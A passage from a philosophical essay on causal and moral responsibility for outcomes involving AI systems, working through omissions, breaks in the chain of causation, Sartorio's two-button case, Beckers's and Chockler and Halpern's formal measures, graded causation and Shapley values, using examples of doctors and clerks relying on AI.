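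Liability for an omission usually requires a duty. Moore lists three exceptions to the general rule that people are not liable for failing to prevent harm: a special status, an undertaking to help, and having created the danger. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* describes a woman who gave her sister heroin. The Court of Appeal held that she had a duty to act once she realised her sister had overdosed. Someone who starts an AI agent and then watches it delete a hospital's records might be in a similar position, even if monitoring the agent was not their job.

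Overruling a machine can be an act rather than an omission. If the AI has booked a biopsy and the doctor cancels it, she removes something that would have prevented the harm, like someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns. Moore says that the law often treats the person who holds back the lifeguard as a cause of the drowning, though it sometimes treats these cases like omissions. The patient misses the same biopsy whether the doctor cancels it or never orders it, so the difference should matter little to an investigator.

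Wright considers overdetermined omissions, where either of two failures to act would have been enough for the outcome, the most difficult causation cases. Suppose an overseer never presses a machine's stop button, and the button was broken anyway. Pressing the button would not have stopped the machine, and neither would repairing it, since nobody pressed it. According to Moore, the law usually holds neither party liable in such cases, whereas it holds both liable in the case of the two fires. Both faults needed correcting, even though nobody tried the broken button, so an accident report that left out either one would be a poor guide to preventing the next accident.

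### When the AI shaped the decision

Suppose instead that the AI marks the scan as clear, and the doctor trusts it and clears the patient. The AI's output influenced her decision, and her decision led to the late diagnosis, so both can be causes of it. Her decision is still a cause even though it had causes of its own.

This holds even if she always does what the AI recommends. In Halpern and Pearl's terms, an intervention on her decision overrides the equation that normally makes it match the AI's output. The investigator leaves the output at "clear", sets her decision to "biopsy", and finds that the diagnosis comes on time.

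When an overworked doctor signs whatever the AI proposes, her signature is still a cause of the report going out. The but-for test compares what she did with what she could have done instead, and she could have refused to sign. Her patients would have had the same reports if there had been no doctor, but the test doesn't compare having a doctor with having none. A hospital might make that comparison when deciding whether to keep the post.

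It is often harder to show that the AI's advice was a cause of her decision. Honoré points out in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law*, that people usually decide for several reasons. The doctor may have cleared the patient because the image looked clean to her, the patient was young and the AI agreed. Perhaps nobody can say whether she would have decided differently without the AI's agreement. Honoré thinks advice can still contribute to a decision if the person took it into account and the reasons together were enough to lead to that decision.

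The NESS test allows for this in principle. The AI's agreement is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of reasons sufficient for her decision. But as Honoré notes, critics object that the test relies on reliable generalisations about what leads to what, and human decisions don't follow settled patterns. There is no known law that a clean-looking image and a young patient are enough for this doctor. If the hospital had her write down her own reading before she saw the AI's, an investigator could at least tell whether she had changed her mind.

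### Free acts that break the chain

Some writers think a person's decision can stop earlier conditions from counting as causes of the outcome. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré require a cause to be a necessary condition of the outcome, or at least to pass something like the NESS test (being a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions). They treat most conditions that qualify as background, and count only voluntary, informed human acts and abnormal coincidences as causes. If another such act or coincidence comes later, everything before it becomes background too.

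English criminal law follows a similar rule. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that someone who supplies an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter if a fully informed and responsible adult chooses to take it and dies. The Court of Appeal's *Field 2026 EWCA Crim 413 press summary* (2026) restates the principle that another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate and informed.

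A doctor who defers to a wrong recommendation rarely meets that standard. She signs the report deliberately, but she doesn't intend to miss a cancer and doesn't know that the AI is wrong. She may not be entirely free either, if the hospital disciplines doctors who depart from the AI's advice. Moore adds that the later person must usually intend the harm or be reckless about it, and that carelessness is not enough. So the AI's error remains a cause of the late diagnosis, along with her signature.

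If a supplier warns a user that the system sometimes makes mistakes, she still does not know that it is wrong about this patient. The supplier would have a stronger reply than this general warning if it had told her that the system fails on images from her scanner and she had relied on it anyway.

The doctor who overruled the flag wasn't deferring to anyone, but if months of false alarms taught her to distrust the system, those alarms are also among the causes of the outcome. They remain causes even though her decision was free and deliberate, because she didn't know that this alarm was right.

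An AI's output is not a voluntary human act, so it cannot break the chain of causation the way such an act would. If a clerk tells an AI agent to pay one invoice and it pays forty, the clerk's instruction is still a cause of the extra payments, unless the malfunction was so unusual that it counts as a coincidence.

Other areas of law are less ready to treat a later human act as breaking the chain of causation. In a case described by Oxford University Press, a company kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap, and an unknown person opened the tap and let the diesel run into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution because the stranger's act was normal rather than extraordinary, though the courts later confined this approach to the statute in question. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), an insurance case, the UK Supreme Court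 said that human actions do not generally remove a causal connection, provided they are not wholly unreasonable or erratic. Trusting a machine that is usually right is neither extraordinary nor erratic, so on either approach the AI's error would remain a cause.

Honoré defends limits on causation partly because they let people regard their successes and failures as their own. Without such limits, a student's exam result would belong equally to the teacher, the parents and whoever paid the fees. Critics reply that the criteria for these limits are too vague to settle difficult cases, and that a method that works well for explaining events may not suit deciding who is responsible for them.

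Hart and Honoré's view works best for people who exploit a machine's error. Suppose a company pays an invoice only if both an AI and a clerk approve it. The AI wrongly passes a forged invoice, and the clerk, who is working with the forger, approves it too. The clerk's act is free, deliberate and informed, so Hart and Honoré would call the loss the clerk's doing and the AI's approval mere background. That is a reasonable way to describe a theft, but the AI's approval is still a but-for cause, because a refusal would have stopped the clerk. The company should therefore find out why the system passed the invoice.

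## Why causal responsibility comes first in judging the past, and what blame adds

A company that finds out why its AI approved a forged invoice learns something useful even if none of its staff deserve blame. But people usually also want to know who should answer for a loss, and some writers think the causes have to be settled first. Douer and Meyer lean this way. They consider it critical to analyze what a person contributed to an accident involving an intelligent system when an employer is deciding whether to discipline that person.

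### The argument for starting with causes

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A judgment about the past concerns a particular outcome, such as this patient's late diagnosis.
2. People had their roles before the outcome and would have had the same roles without it, so a role is not evidence of what anyone did to bring it about.
3. Nobody deserves blame for an outcome, and the law seldom makes anyone liable for one, unless they contributed to it.
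4. Therefore, before blaming people for an outcome or making them pay for it, an investigator has to establish that they contributed to it.

This applies only to judgments about outcomes. A hospital can decide that a doctor read a scan carelessly without knowing what happened to the patient, and it might reprimand her even if the patient was healthy. Beckers describes an assassin whose bullet misses because the victim has already collapsed from someone else's shot. The assassin is not responsible for the death, but his act is still blameworthy.

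The premise about roles should be uncontroversial. The premise about blame and liability, which matters most, has wide support. Douer and Meyer note that legal writers treat causal responsibility as a major factor in liability and punishment, and that psychologists who study how people explain events treat it as a primary condition for blame and praise.

According to Porter and colleagues, causal responsibility is necessary for both liability and moral attributability. An outcome is morally attributable to a person if it came from their voluntary agency, so that it is reasonable to ask for their reasons. Attributability is in turn necessary for moral accountability, which means that the person deserves resentment, punishment or a demand for an apology. Liability also requires a legal duty, and accountability also requires a moral duty or a general standard of care that the person failed to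 meet. The law has exceptions, such as vicarious liability.

Even if causation is necessary for blame, an investigator doesn't have to look into it first. Blame has several necessary conditions, and a person is not to blame if any of them fails. If the doctor was delirious with fever, the hospital could excuse her without knowing anything about the tumour. Porter and colleagues begin with causal responsibility in their worked example, a fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one, but they say that an investigator could begin with roles instead.

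Investigators still have good reason to begin with causes, because the other conditions are hard to apply until they know which act or omission mattered. In Tempe, for example, an investigator who asked only whether the safety driver could have braked in the last second would excuse her and overlook her earlier failure to watch the road.

### Vincent on the surplus of causes

Vincent argues that an outcome has too many causes for them to show who is responsible. A council race in Walton, Kentucky, shows the problem. Bobby McDonald and Olivia Ballou tied on 669 votes each, as Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*. McDonald's wife, Katie, had not voted. She had been working extra hours and woke about ten minutes before the polls closed, and he told her that one vote wouldn't matter.

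Assuming Katie would have voted for her husband, her absence was a but-for cause of the tie. So was the absence of every other supporter of his who stayed at home. People who single out Katie do so because they expect a candidate's wife to vote for him. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) summarises Vincent's view, picking one cause out of many is questionable without a good reason, and people's duties can supply that reason.

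Vincent therefore relates the senses of responsibility differently from Porter and colleagues. In her account, causal and role responsibility together determine outcome responsibility, which is the relation between a person and an outcome that is properly theirs. Outcome responsibility and the person's general character then determine liability, which includes moral as well as legal burdens. Lagnado and Gerstenberg suggest that if Katie had skipped the vote to meet a lover, she would be no more responsible for the tie, but people would blame her more.

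Vincent is right that causation is not enough, but an inquiry can still start with it. According to the same summary, people who ask who is responsible first trace the outcome to someone's actions, then use duties to choose among the people they have found. Her point is stronger for omissions. Nobody can investigate everyone who failed to order a biopsy, so it makes sense to check the rota early for candidates. The investigator must still ask whether a biopsy ordered by any of them would have changed the diagnosis.

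The map also makes causal responsibility depend partly on capacity, which is less convincing. If a doctor with a high fever clears the patient, she delays the diagnosis just as much as a healthy doctor would. Her fever may excuse her, but her decision is still a cause of the delay. Capacity matters more for omissions, because it is odd to trace an outcome to someone's failure to act if they could not have acted.

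In an earlier article, *What Do You Mean I Should Take Responsibility for My Own Ill Health?* (2009), Vincent also distinguishes being responsible for an outcome from having to do something about it. Suppose a driver is responsible for an accident that badly injures a child. It does not follow that he should call his insurer, pay the family something extra or become the child's permanent carer. Each of these conclusions also requires what Vincent calls a reactive norm, a rule about how to treat people responsible for a given kind of outcome. Such rules need their own justification, for example that they deter careless driving or that justice requires repair. So a hospital that has shown the doctor to be responsible for the late diagnosis still needs an argument for suspending her instead of retraining her.

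### Sartorio's two buttons

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, argues against the premise that being responsible for an outcome requires contributing to it. In her main example, a dangerous chemical has leaked at a plant and will explode unless someone seals the room at once. To seal it, two workers in different rooms must each press a button at the same moment, two seconds from now. They have no time to contact each other, but both know what they are supposed to do. Each independently decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

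We can call the workers Ann and Ben. In a second version of the story, nobody is in Ben's room, and a machine is set to press his button, but the button gets stuck. Ann, who knows nothing about this, again ignores her own button, and the plant again explodes.

Sartorio argues as follows, with the names added:

1. Ann is responsible for the explosion when Ben ignores his button.
2. Her failure to press her button did not cause the explosion when the other button was stuck.
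3. If her failure did not cause the explosion when the other button was stuck, it did not cause it when Ben ignored his.
4. So her failure did not cause the explosion when Ben ignored his button.
5. Nothing else that she did or failed to do caused it.
6. So a person can be responsible for an outcome without having caused it.

In support of the first premise, Sartorio points out that if Ben's laziness excused Ann, then Ann's would excuse Ben. Both would be excused, although the plant exploded only because both behaved badly. If a button had been stuck instead, Sartorio thinks Ann would merely be lucky, and would be responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion but not for the explosion.

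The second premise rests on the fact that pressing only one button would have achieved nothing. Sartorio compares Ann to someone who stays on the beach while a child drowns, unaware that sharks would have stopped any rescue. She argues that if staying on the beach caused the death, we would have no principled way to avoid counting almost any omission as a cause of almost anything that followed it.

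The third premise is that Ann's omission had the same effect whether a person or a machine left the other button unpressed. Likewise, if two stones hit a window together, the first has the same effect whether a person or a catapult threw the second.

The second premise is the easiest to resist. Under the NESS test, the leak and Ann's failure to press her button are together enough for the explosion, whatever happens to the other button, but the leak alone is not. Her omission is therefore a cause in both versions, so the case is not an example of responsibility without causation. Sartorio accepts that theories that define a cause as something sufficient in the circumstances will probably give this result. But anyone who relies on it must also say that the person on the beach helped to cause the drowning, whether or not there were sharks. They must also either find another way to excuse Ann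 when the other button is stuck or say that she is responsible then too. Ann's case has the same structure as that of the overseer who never presses a broken stop button, which lawyers find difficult, and neither answer is fully satisfactory.

Even on Sartorio's view, responsibility for an outcome depends on causation, though less directly. Her replacement principle is that people are responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it. In the first version, the cause was the workers' failure to press both buttons together, and each worker is responsible for that joint failure. She compares this to someone who sits still at the end of a concert and seems rude to a friend. The failure to clap caused the friend's opinion, but neither hand's stillness did, because moving only one hand would not have been clapping.

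So an investigator who accepts Sartorio's argument would still need to find out what caused the explosion before deciding who is responsible for it. But they would have to look for what people jointly failed to do, as well as what each of them contributed.

Sartorio's distinction between human and mechanical failures is harder to apply to AI. Suppose a bank can stop an AI agent's transfer only if a clerk and a second checker both object within ten seconds, and neither does. On her view, the clerk is responsible for the loss if the second checker is a lazy colleague, but probably not if it is a program that crashed. This is hard to accept if the clerk didn't know whether the second checker was a person or a program. And if the program crashed because its supplier skipped testing, the failure was partly human.

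### Gardner on being able to answer

Gardner suggests starting instead from what he calls basic responsibility, the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. In a justification, the person claims to have had good enough reasons for what they did. In an excuse, they admit that they lacked such reasons, but claim good reasons for having been so frightened, angry or confused that they did it anyway.

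Gardner argues that people without this ability are not candidates for blame and cannot even do wrong, since only someone who can follow reasons can violate a norm. He sets causal responsibility aside, so he does not say that answering comes before it. But he agrees with the philosopher J. R. Lucas that people mostly want to know who is responsible so that they can ask that person why they did it. This suggests that the hospital should talk to the doctor before it reconstructs the growth of the tumour.

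Talking to her early is useful because her reasons for clearing the patient are evidence about causes, and she can give them before anyone knows whether a biopsy would have found the cancer. For example, she may say that she had stopped trusting the flags after months of false alarms. But nobody can fairly ask her to answer for more than her decision to clear the patient until there is some reason to think that it led to the late diagnosis.

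One of Gardner's examples also shows that causing an outcome is separate from being able to answer for it. A hits B, and B knocks C over. In one version, the blow sends B falling into C, so B has no reasons to give for knocking C over. In another, the blow provokes B, who mistakes C for A and lashes out, so B has an explanation, though a poor one. B is part of the cause of C's fall in both versions, so learning that B can answer for himself would not tell us how C came to fall.

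### Capacity, control and knowledge

Blame requires capacity responsibility as well as a causal contribution. Porter and colleagues add a control condition (the person could practically have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome) and a knowledge condition (the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences). Someone acting under duress fails the control condition.

If the doctor was well that day, she probably meets all of these conditions. She could have ordered a biopsy, and she knew that flagged scans sometimes show cancer. The late diagnosis is therefore attributable to her, and the patient can reasonably ask for her reasons. Whether she is also accountable depends on whether she fell short of a standard of care, which she did if she dismissed the alert without reading it.

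A person can have all the general abilities that blame presupposes and still be unable to use them in a given situation. A good driver with half a second to react, for example, may not be able to avoid a collision. This distinction matters more as machines take over more of the work. Douer and Meyer argue that people have less control as systems become more intelligent, because such systems are opaque and too complex for people to supervise.

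Opacity affects knowledge more than control. If the flag on the scan came with no explanation, the doctor could not tell whether the AI had noticed something she had missed. But she could still have ordered a biopsy without understanding the flag. Opacity would be a better excuse if the AI had wrongly marked the scan as clear, because then she might have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Lack of time often reduces a person's control without removing it. Suppose the hospital gives the doctor so many scans that she has twenty seconds for each. She could spend five minutes on this one, but only by leaving other patients' scans unread. She had some choice, but it would be unfair to judge her as if she had plenty of time. Porter and colleagues say that the answers to such questions are often matters of degree, and that the person at the end of the chain may bear some but not all of the fault.

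Faded skill is more complicated. A doctor who has relied on the AI for years may miss faint tumours she would once have spotted. She can still understand, reason and control her conduct, so she has capacity responsibility in the usual sense, but she can no longer see these tumours. Whether that excuses her depends on whether she could have foreseen the decline and done something about it.

Vincent's version of the sea captain's story has a similar structure. The defence attorney blames the captain's misconduct on alcohol and depression, and the prosecution's medical experts reply that he was fully responsible when he started drinking. His capacity when he lost the ship matters less, because he could have stayed sober. Similarly, the doctor might be to blame for letting her skill fade, or the hospital for never giving her scans to read unaided. Either accusation raises the causal question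 again, since more practice might not have helped her find this tumour.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody seems to meet all the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Their makers and operators cannot fully predict how these machines will behave, so he argued that nobody has enough control over that behaviour to be fairly held responsible for it.

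Douer and Meyer use the same phrase for the difficulty of assessing how responsible a human was for a past event. Better evidence could close that gap but not the one Matthias describes, because he claims that nobody is responsible, however well we understand what happened.

Porter and colleagues reply that responsibility for what an AI does must trace back to the people and institutions that designed, deployed and used it, unless we allow that "responsibility can simply evaporate". This argument is weak on its own, because when lightning burns down a barn, there may be nobody to blame even though no responsibility has been lost.

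A better reply is that Matthias asks for too much foresight. The knowledge condition does not require anyone to predict the system's exact output. A supplier can know that its software will miss some tumours, even if it can't know which ones, and it can measure how many and tell the hospital. The hospital can foresee that doctors with too many scans will stop checking. Uber's engineers could easily have foreseen that their car would meet someone crossing away from a crosswalk, even though they could not have known it would be Elaine Herzberg. They also had control in the relevant sense, because they could have designed for such people or kept the car off public roads.

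Most apparent gaps probably close in this way, though the answer may be untidy. Porter and colleagues mention the "problem of many hands", in which so many people influence a complex system that it is very hard to trace responsibility to individuals accurately or fairly. For example, fifty engineers may each have made a small mistake that would have been harmless without the others, which leaves too many candidates for responsibility rather than none.

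Some failures will still be nobody's fault. A supplier may test a system properly and a hospital may introduce it carefully, yet it may fail in a way that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. It would be wrong to invent a culprit in such a case, but the supplier may still owe the patient an explanation and some help. Similarly, the contractor in the example from Adams owed the college something for the late building, though the delay was not his fault.

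Demirtas, in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, accepts the responsibility gap for a more radical reason. What an AI does is at best a consequence of people's actions, and on this view the consequences of our actions are irrelevant to our responsibility. The gap is therefore not new, since older technologies raise the same concern. Demirtas also thinks it is not worrying, because it does not rule out just punishment, accountability or duties of repair when an AI causes harm.

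This view resembles the view that a passing bird cannot make one assassin morally better than another. If this view about blame is correct, finding out what the doctor contributed to the late diagnosis would not help anyone decide how blameworthy she is. That finding would still matter to the hospital, which has to prevent the next missed cancer.

### Beckers's definition

Beckers offers a formal definition of moral responsibility that joins a causal condition to an epistemic one, meaning a condition about what the person believed. He assumes that the person had control over the action. The person is then responsible for an outcome if the action caused it, under his version of the NESS test, and if at least one of two things was true when they acted:

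- They believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
- They believed that some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but would have made it less likely that they would be a cause of it.

Let *a* be the action, *a′* an alternative and *O* the outcome, and let Pr be probability according to the person's own beliefs. The epistemic condition holds if Pr(*O* | *a*) > Pr(*O* | *a′*). It also holds if these two probabilities are equal and Pr(*a* causes *O*) > Pr(*a′* causes *O*).

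At the company that releases a payment if either a clerk or an AI approves it, the clerk knows that an invoice is forged and believes there is a 60% chance that the AI will approve it. Refusing would therefore lower the chance of payment from 100% to 60%, by her estimate. She and the AI approve the payment at the same moment. She is responsible for the loss because her approval was a cause of the payment and she believed that refusing would make it less likely.

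Now suppose she is certain that the AI will approve, so the chance of payment is 1 whatever she does. She is still responsible, because she could have avoided being a cause without making the loss any more likely. If she had refused, the AI alone would have caused the payment. This seems right, because otherwise two clerks who were each certain that the other would approve could rob the company without either being responsible. Beckers makes the same point about members of a firing squad.

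He gives the probability of the outcome priority over the probability of causing it, because people could otherwise avoid responsibility by making harm more likely. In one of his examples, an assassin thinks an explosion is 60% likely and flips a switch that makes it certain. Because of the bomb's wiring, flipping the switch also reduces the chance that the assassin will be one of the causes, from 60% to 40%. The bomb goes off because of what he did, and he is clearly responsible.

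Beckers also proposes measuring a person's degree of responsibility by how much they believed they were raising the probability of the outcome, compared with the best alternative, plus a weighted amount for raising the probability of being a cause. The clerk who gave the AI a 60% chance of approving scores 0.4 more than the clerk who was certain of approval. This score does not measure how much of the loss each clerk caused. Whether blame should follow causal shares is disputed, and Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that leading theories of causation cannot capture the differences that would matter.

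The definition is less helpful in the doctor's case. A biopsy almost always reduces the chance of missing a cancer, so nearly every doctor who clears a flagged patient and turns out to be wrong will count as responsible, however good her reasons were. Beckers would not call this a mistake, because he treats responsibility as a weaker notion that comes before blame. He leaves out the downsides of the alternatives, which for a doctor include the needless biopsies she would order if she never overruled a flag.

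A more serious problem is that the definition relies on what the person actually believed. Suppose one doctor studies the image for ten minutes and concludes there is a 5% chance of cancer, while another ignores the flag and assumes the chance is 1%. Both wrongly clear the patient. On Beckers's measure, the careful doctor is more responsible, because she believed she was taking the bigger risk. Porter and colleagues' knowledge condition is better here because it depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, and the careless doctor could have foreseen more if she had looked.

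## Whether causal responsibility can be divided into shares

Beckers's score is based on what people believed. People also try to grade causation itself. A hospital manager might report that the doctor was 30% responsible for the outcome and the AI 70%, but it is not obvious what these numbers mean.

Shares of causal responsibility could be portions of the outcome. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) describes two workers who pick 1,000 apples between them. Suzy picks 600 and Billy 400, so 60% of the harvest depends on Suzy. Similarly, if a clerk lets through 30 forged invoices and an AI working separately lets through another 70, all for the same amount, the clerk causes 30% of the loss. This method doesn't work for outcomes that can't be divided, such as a death.

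The figure could also be a probability. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain tumour die even with prompt treatment, that 30% die after an eight-month delay, and that delay never saves anyone. Then one in three of those who die after a delay would have lived with prompt treatment. In the doctor's case, one-third would be the chance that her decision caused the death, rather than her share of it. Chockler and Halpern do the same calculation for a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%.

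On the disputed reading, the doctor made 30% of the causal contribution to a single, indivisible outcome. This makes no sense on a threshold view, because her decision either was a cause of the outcome or was not. On a graded view, one cause can contribute more than another to the same outcome.

### Counting the changes that would make someone decisive

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of a cause as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

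In the election won 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one voter could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so each has degree 1.

In the company's case, a clerk and an AI approve a forged invoice at the same moment. If one approval is enough, the payment would depend on the clerk only if the AI had refused. Because this takes one change, the clerk's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and so is the AI's. If both approvals are necessary, each has degree 1.

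These degrees are not shares, because they don't always add up to 1. The two halves happen to, but the degrees add up to 2 when both approvals are necessary, to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the landslide. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. It would have been, because the number measures how close someone came to being decisive.

Degrees of causal responsibility are useful for designing safeguards. Suppose a clerk and an AI both refuse a forged invoice, and either refusal would have been enough to stop it. Each refusal has degree 1/2, which means the invoice would still have been stopped if one of them had mistakenly approved it. If a refusal has degree 1, there was no backup.

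Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does not depend on the size of each person's contribution. In one of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They give each person a degree of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, since removing either pile alone would have prevented the collapse. They propose weighting the contributions by pounds, but that doesn't help here, because the weights matter only when something else must change before a person's contribution becomes decisive.

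The degree can also depend on which hypothetical cases the investigator allows. Suppose one approval is enough to release a payment. The AI approves at 9:00, and the money leaves before the clerk approves at 9:05. The clerk's degree is 0. If the investigator holds fixed that the clerk's approval released nothing, the payment depends on the AI alone, and the AI's degree is 1. But the clerk's approval would have released the money if the AI had refused. An investigator who therefore rules out the case where the AI refuses, the clerk approves and no money leaves will give the AI a degree of 1/2.

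### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for uncertainty by averaging a person's degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how probable they thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one rifle contains live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

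Suppose the clerk knows that the invoice is forged and thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI will approve it at the same moment. If one approval is enough, her degree of responsibility will be 1/2 if the AI approves and 1 if it refuses. Her degree of blame is

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

When both approvals are necessary, her degree of responsibility is 1 if the AI approves and 0 if it refuses, because a refusal means there is no loss. Her degree of blame is 0.6.

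Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" differs from ordinary blame because they deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives she had, which matter for moral judgments. If one approval is enough to pass a forged invoice and the clerk is sure that nine AIs will also approve it, her degree of blame is only 1/10. That seems far too low if she knows the invoice is forged.

If the score is based on actual beliefs, it also favours careless people, as Beckers's does. The careful doctor who estimated a 5% chance of cancer scores 0.05 for the late diagnosis, and the careless one who assumed 1% scores 0.01. But Chockler and Halpern also allow an investigator to use the beliefs a person should have had. They describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 by his actual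 beliefs, but high by the beliefs he would have had had he known the medical literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, if a proper look at the scan would have suggested a 5% chance of cancer, the careless doctor's score rises to 0.05, the same as the careful doctor's, though most people would still think the careless one worse.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

Demirtas argues that something can be all or nothing in one respect and still come in degrees. A belief either is or isn't justified, yet some beliefs are better justified than others. Similarly, two things can both be causes of an outcome even if one is more of a cause than the other. If three people carry a heavy table and one holds up a whole side alone, we would naturally say that this person contributed most.

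The philosopher Alex Kaiserman takes a middle position. He thinks one cause can contribute more to an outcome than another, although being a cause does not come in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an example. If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. Kaiserman thinks causes bring about an outcome together in a similar way.

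Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, rejects degrees of both kinds. She argues against the view that civilians are not legitimate targets in war because they contribute much less than soldiers do. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a summary of the article, she illustrates the problem with a bean dish. Black beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have done. The dish contains much less cilantro, but no other herb would have given it its taste. The beans therefore come closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more overall, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

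When a person works with an AI, the AI can easily do most of the work while only the person's contribution is irreplaceable. Suppose an AI drafts a whole radiology report and the doctor adds only her signature. The hospital has three other systems that would have produced the same draft, but it would not have released a report without her signature. Someone who calls the report "95% AI" is measuring how much of the work the AI did and ignoring whether each contribution could have been replaced.

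Goh (2023) replies in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* that Sartorio has not adequately shown that the appearance of degrees is an illusion. Baron and colleagues support Sartorio's conclusion with a different argument, which they call "cutting out the middleman". Suppose one director's actions cost a company a million dollars, another's cost it a hundred thousand, and the company goes bankrupt. We can say that the first director caused more of the losses. Calling the first director "more of a cause" of the bankruptcy adds nothing to that.

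They also doubt that anyone could combine the different measures into one. They imagine that one author of their paper had the main idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Asked who contributed most, they would want to know "most of what?" They appeal to a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. Applied to causes, it means that no method of combining several rankings into a single overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

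- It works whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every separate ranking puts one cause above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two causes does not depend on how they compare with some other cause.
- No single measure always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem is about combining rankings. An investigator who has numbers could take a weighted average instead, but someone would have to choose the weights, and a supplier and a doctor would probably choose different ones.

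Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, accept that no single measure is correct but think degrees are still useful. For example, a well-known map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors, and anyone who wants to reduce obesity has to know which matter most. They also reject Baron and colleagues' suggestion that people who give graded answers in experiments are only expressing doubt, because in one experiment some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause.

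An investigator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides accept the underlying quantities. A hospital can estimate how much of the work the AI did, whether the patient would have received the same report without the doctor, and how much a second reader would have reduced the risk. Reporting a percentage without saying what it measures would be a mistake.

### Whether blame should be proportional to contribution

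Bernstein examines a principle she calls Proportionality, on which a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their actual causal contribution to it. In both cases of her puzzle, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same victim, who dies. In one case a single bullet would have been enough, but in the other the victim is so hardy that it takes two.

It is unclear whether each assassin contributes more when one bullet is enough to kill the victim or when it takes two. In the first case, each assassin does everything needed to kill the victim, while in the second, each could have saved the victim by not shooting. Bernstein thinks that both ways of measuring contribution are reasonable and that there is no clear rule for deciding which one matters for moral responsibility.

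The same puzzle arises for the clerk and the AI, since the company could require either one approval or two. If Proportionality is true and the clerk's causal contribution differs between the two rules, a setting in the payment software could make her more or less responsible. Bernstein calls this "proportionality luck".

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, defend Proportionality, provided that we measure a contribution by how close it comes to being sufficient for the outcome. They imagine a river in which ten units of chemicals will wipe out a species of fish. If company A dumps nine units and company B dumps one, both contributions are necessary, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each company a score of 1. But A seems more responsible, and its nine units were closer to being enough.

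If two companies each dump ten units of pollutant, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If a third company does the same, each company's degree falls to 1/3. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs object that each of the first two companies has done the same thing in both cases, and that if the measure were right, a polluter could reduce its responsibility by inviting others to join in. Kaiserman calls the underlying mistake the "pie fallacy", the assumption that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to share out.

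Their answer to Bernstein's puzzle is that each assassin contributes more when one bullet is enough to kill. But when two are needed, each assassin could also have prevented the death, and deserves additional blame for failing to do so. It can therefore be hard to say in which case each assassin is more to blame, even though it is clear in which case each contributes more.

The pie fallacy is the mistake of treating responsibility as a fixed total to be divided among contributors. A clerk who knowingly approves a forged invoice is no less to blame because nine AIs approved it too. Measuring a contribution by how close it comes to being sufficient for the outcome is less convincing. Hardly anything is sufficient by itself, so the measure has to hold some background circumstances fixed. If an invoice needs approval from both a clerk and an AI, the clerk's approval is sufficient when the AI's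 approval is treated as background, but not when the AI counts as another contributor. The AI's supplier would therefore prefer to treat the AI's approval as background, while the clerk would prefer to count the AI as a contributor.

Proportionality also holds only if everything else relevant to blame is equal, which it seldom is. Baron and colleagues change their bankruptcy example so that the director who lost a million dollars was mildly negligent, while the one who lost a hundred thousand took out unauthorised loans and skipped basic checks. The second director seems more to blame despite causing less of the loss. Talbert's *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* (2024) goes further, using cases from Sartorio and Bernstein to argue that blameworthiness does not depend on such causal facts.

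### Dividing an outcome with Shapley values

Some methods do produce shares of a whole. The most familiar is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. The parties join a group one at a time, in every possible order. Each party's share is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over all the orders. For two parties, A and B, where v is the value of a group, the formula is

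A's share = ½[v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)].

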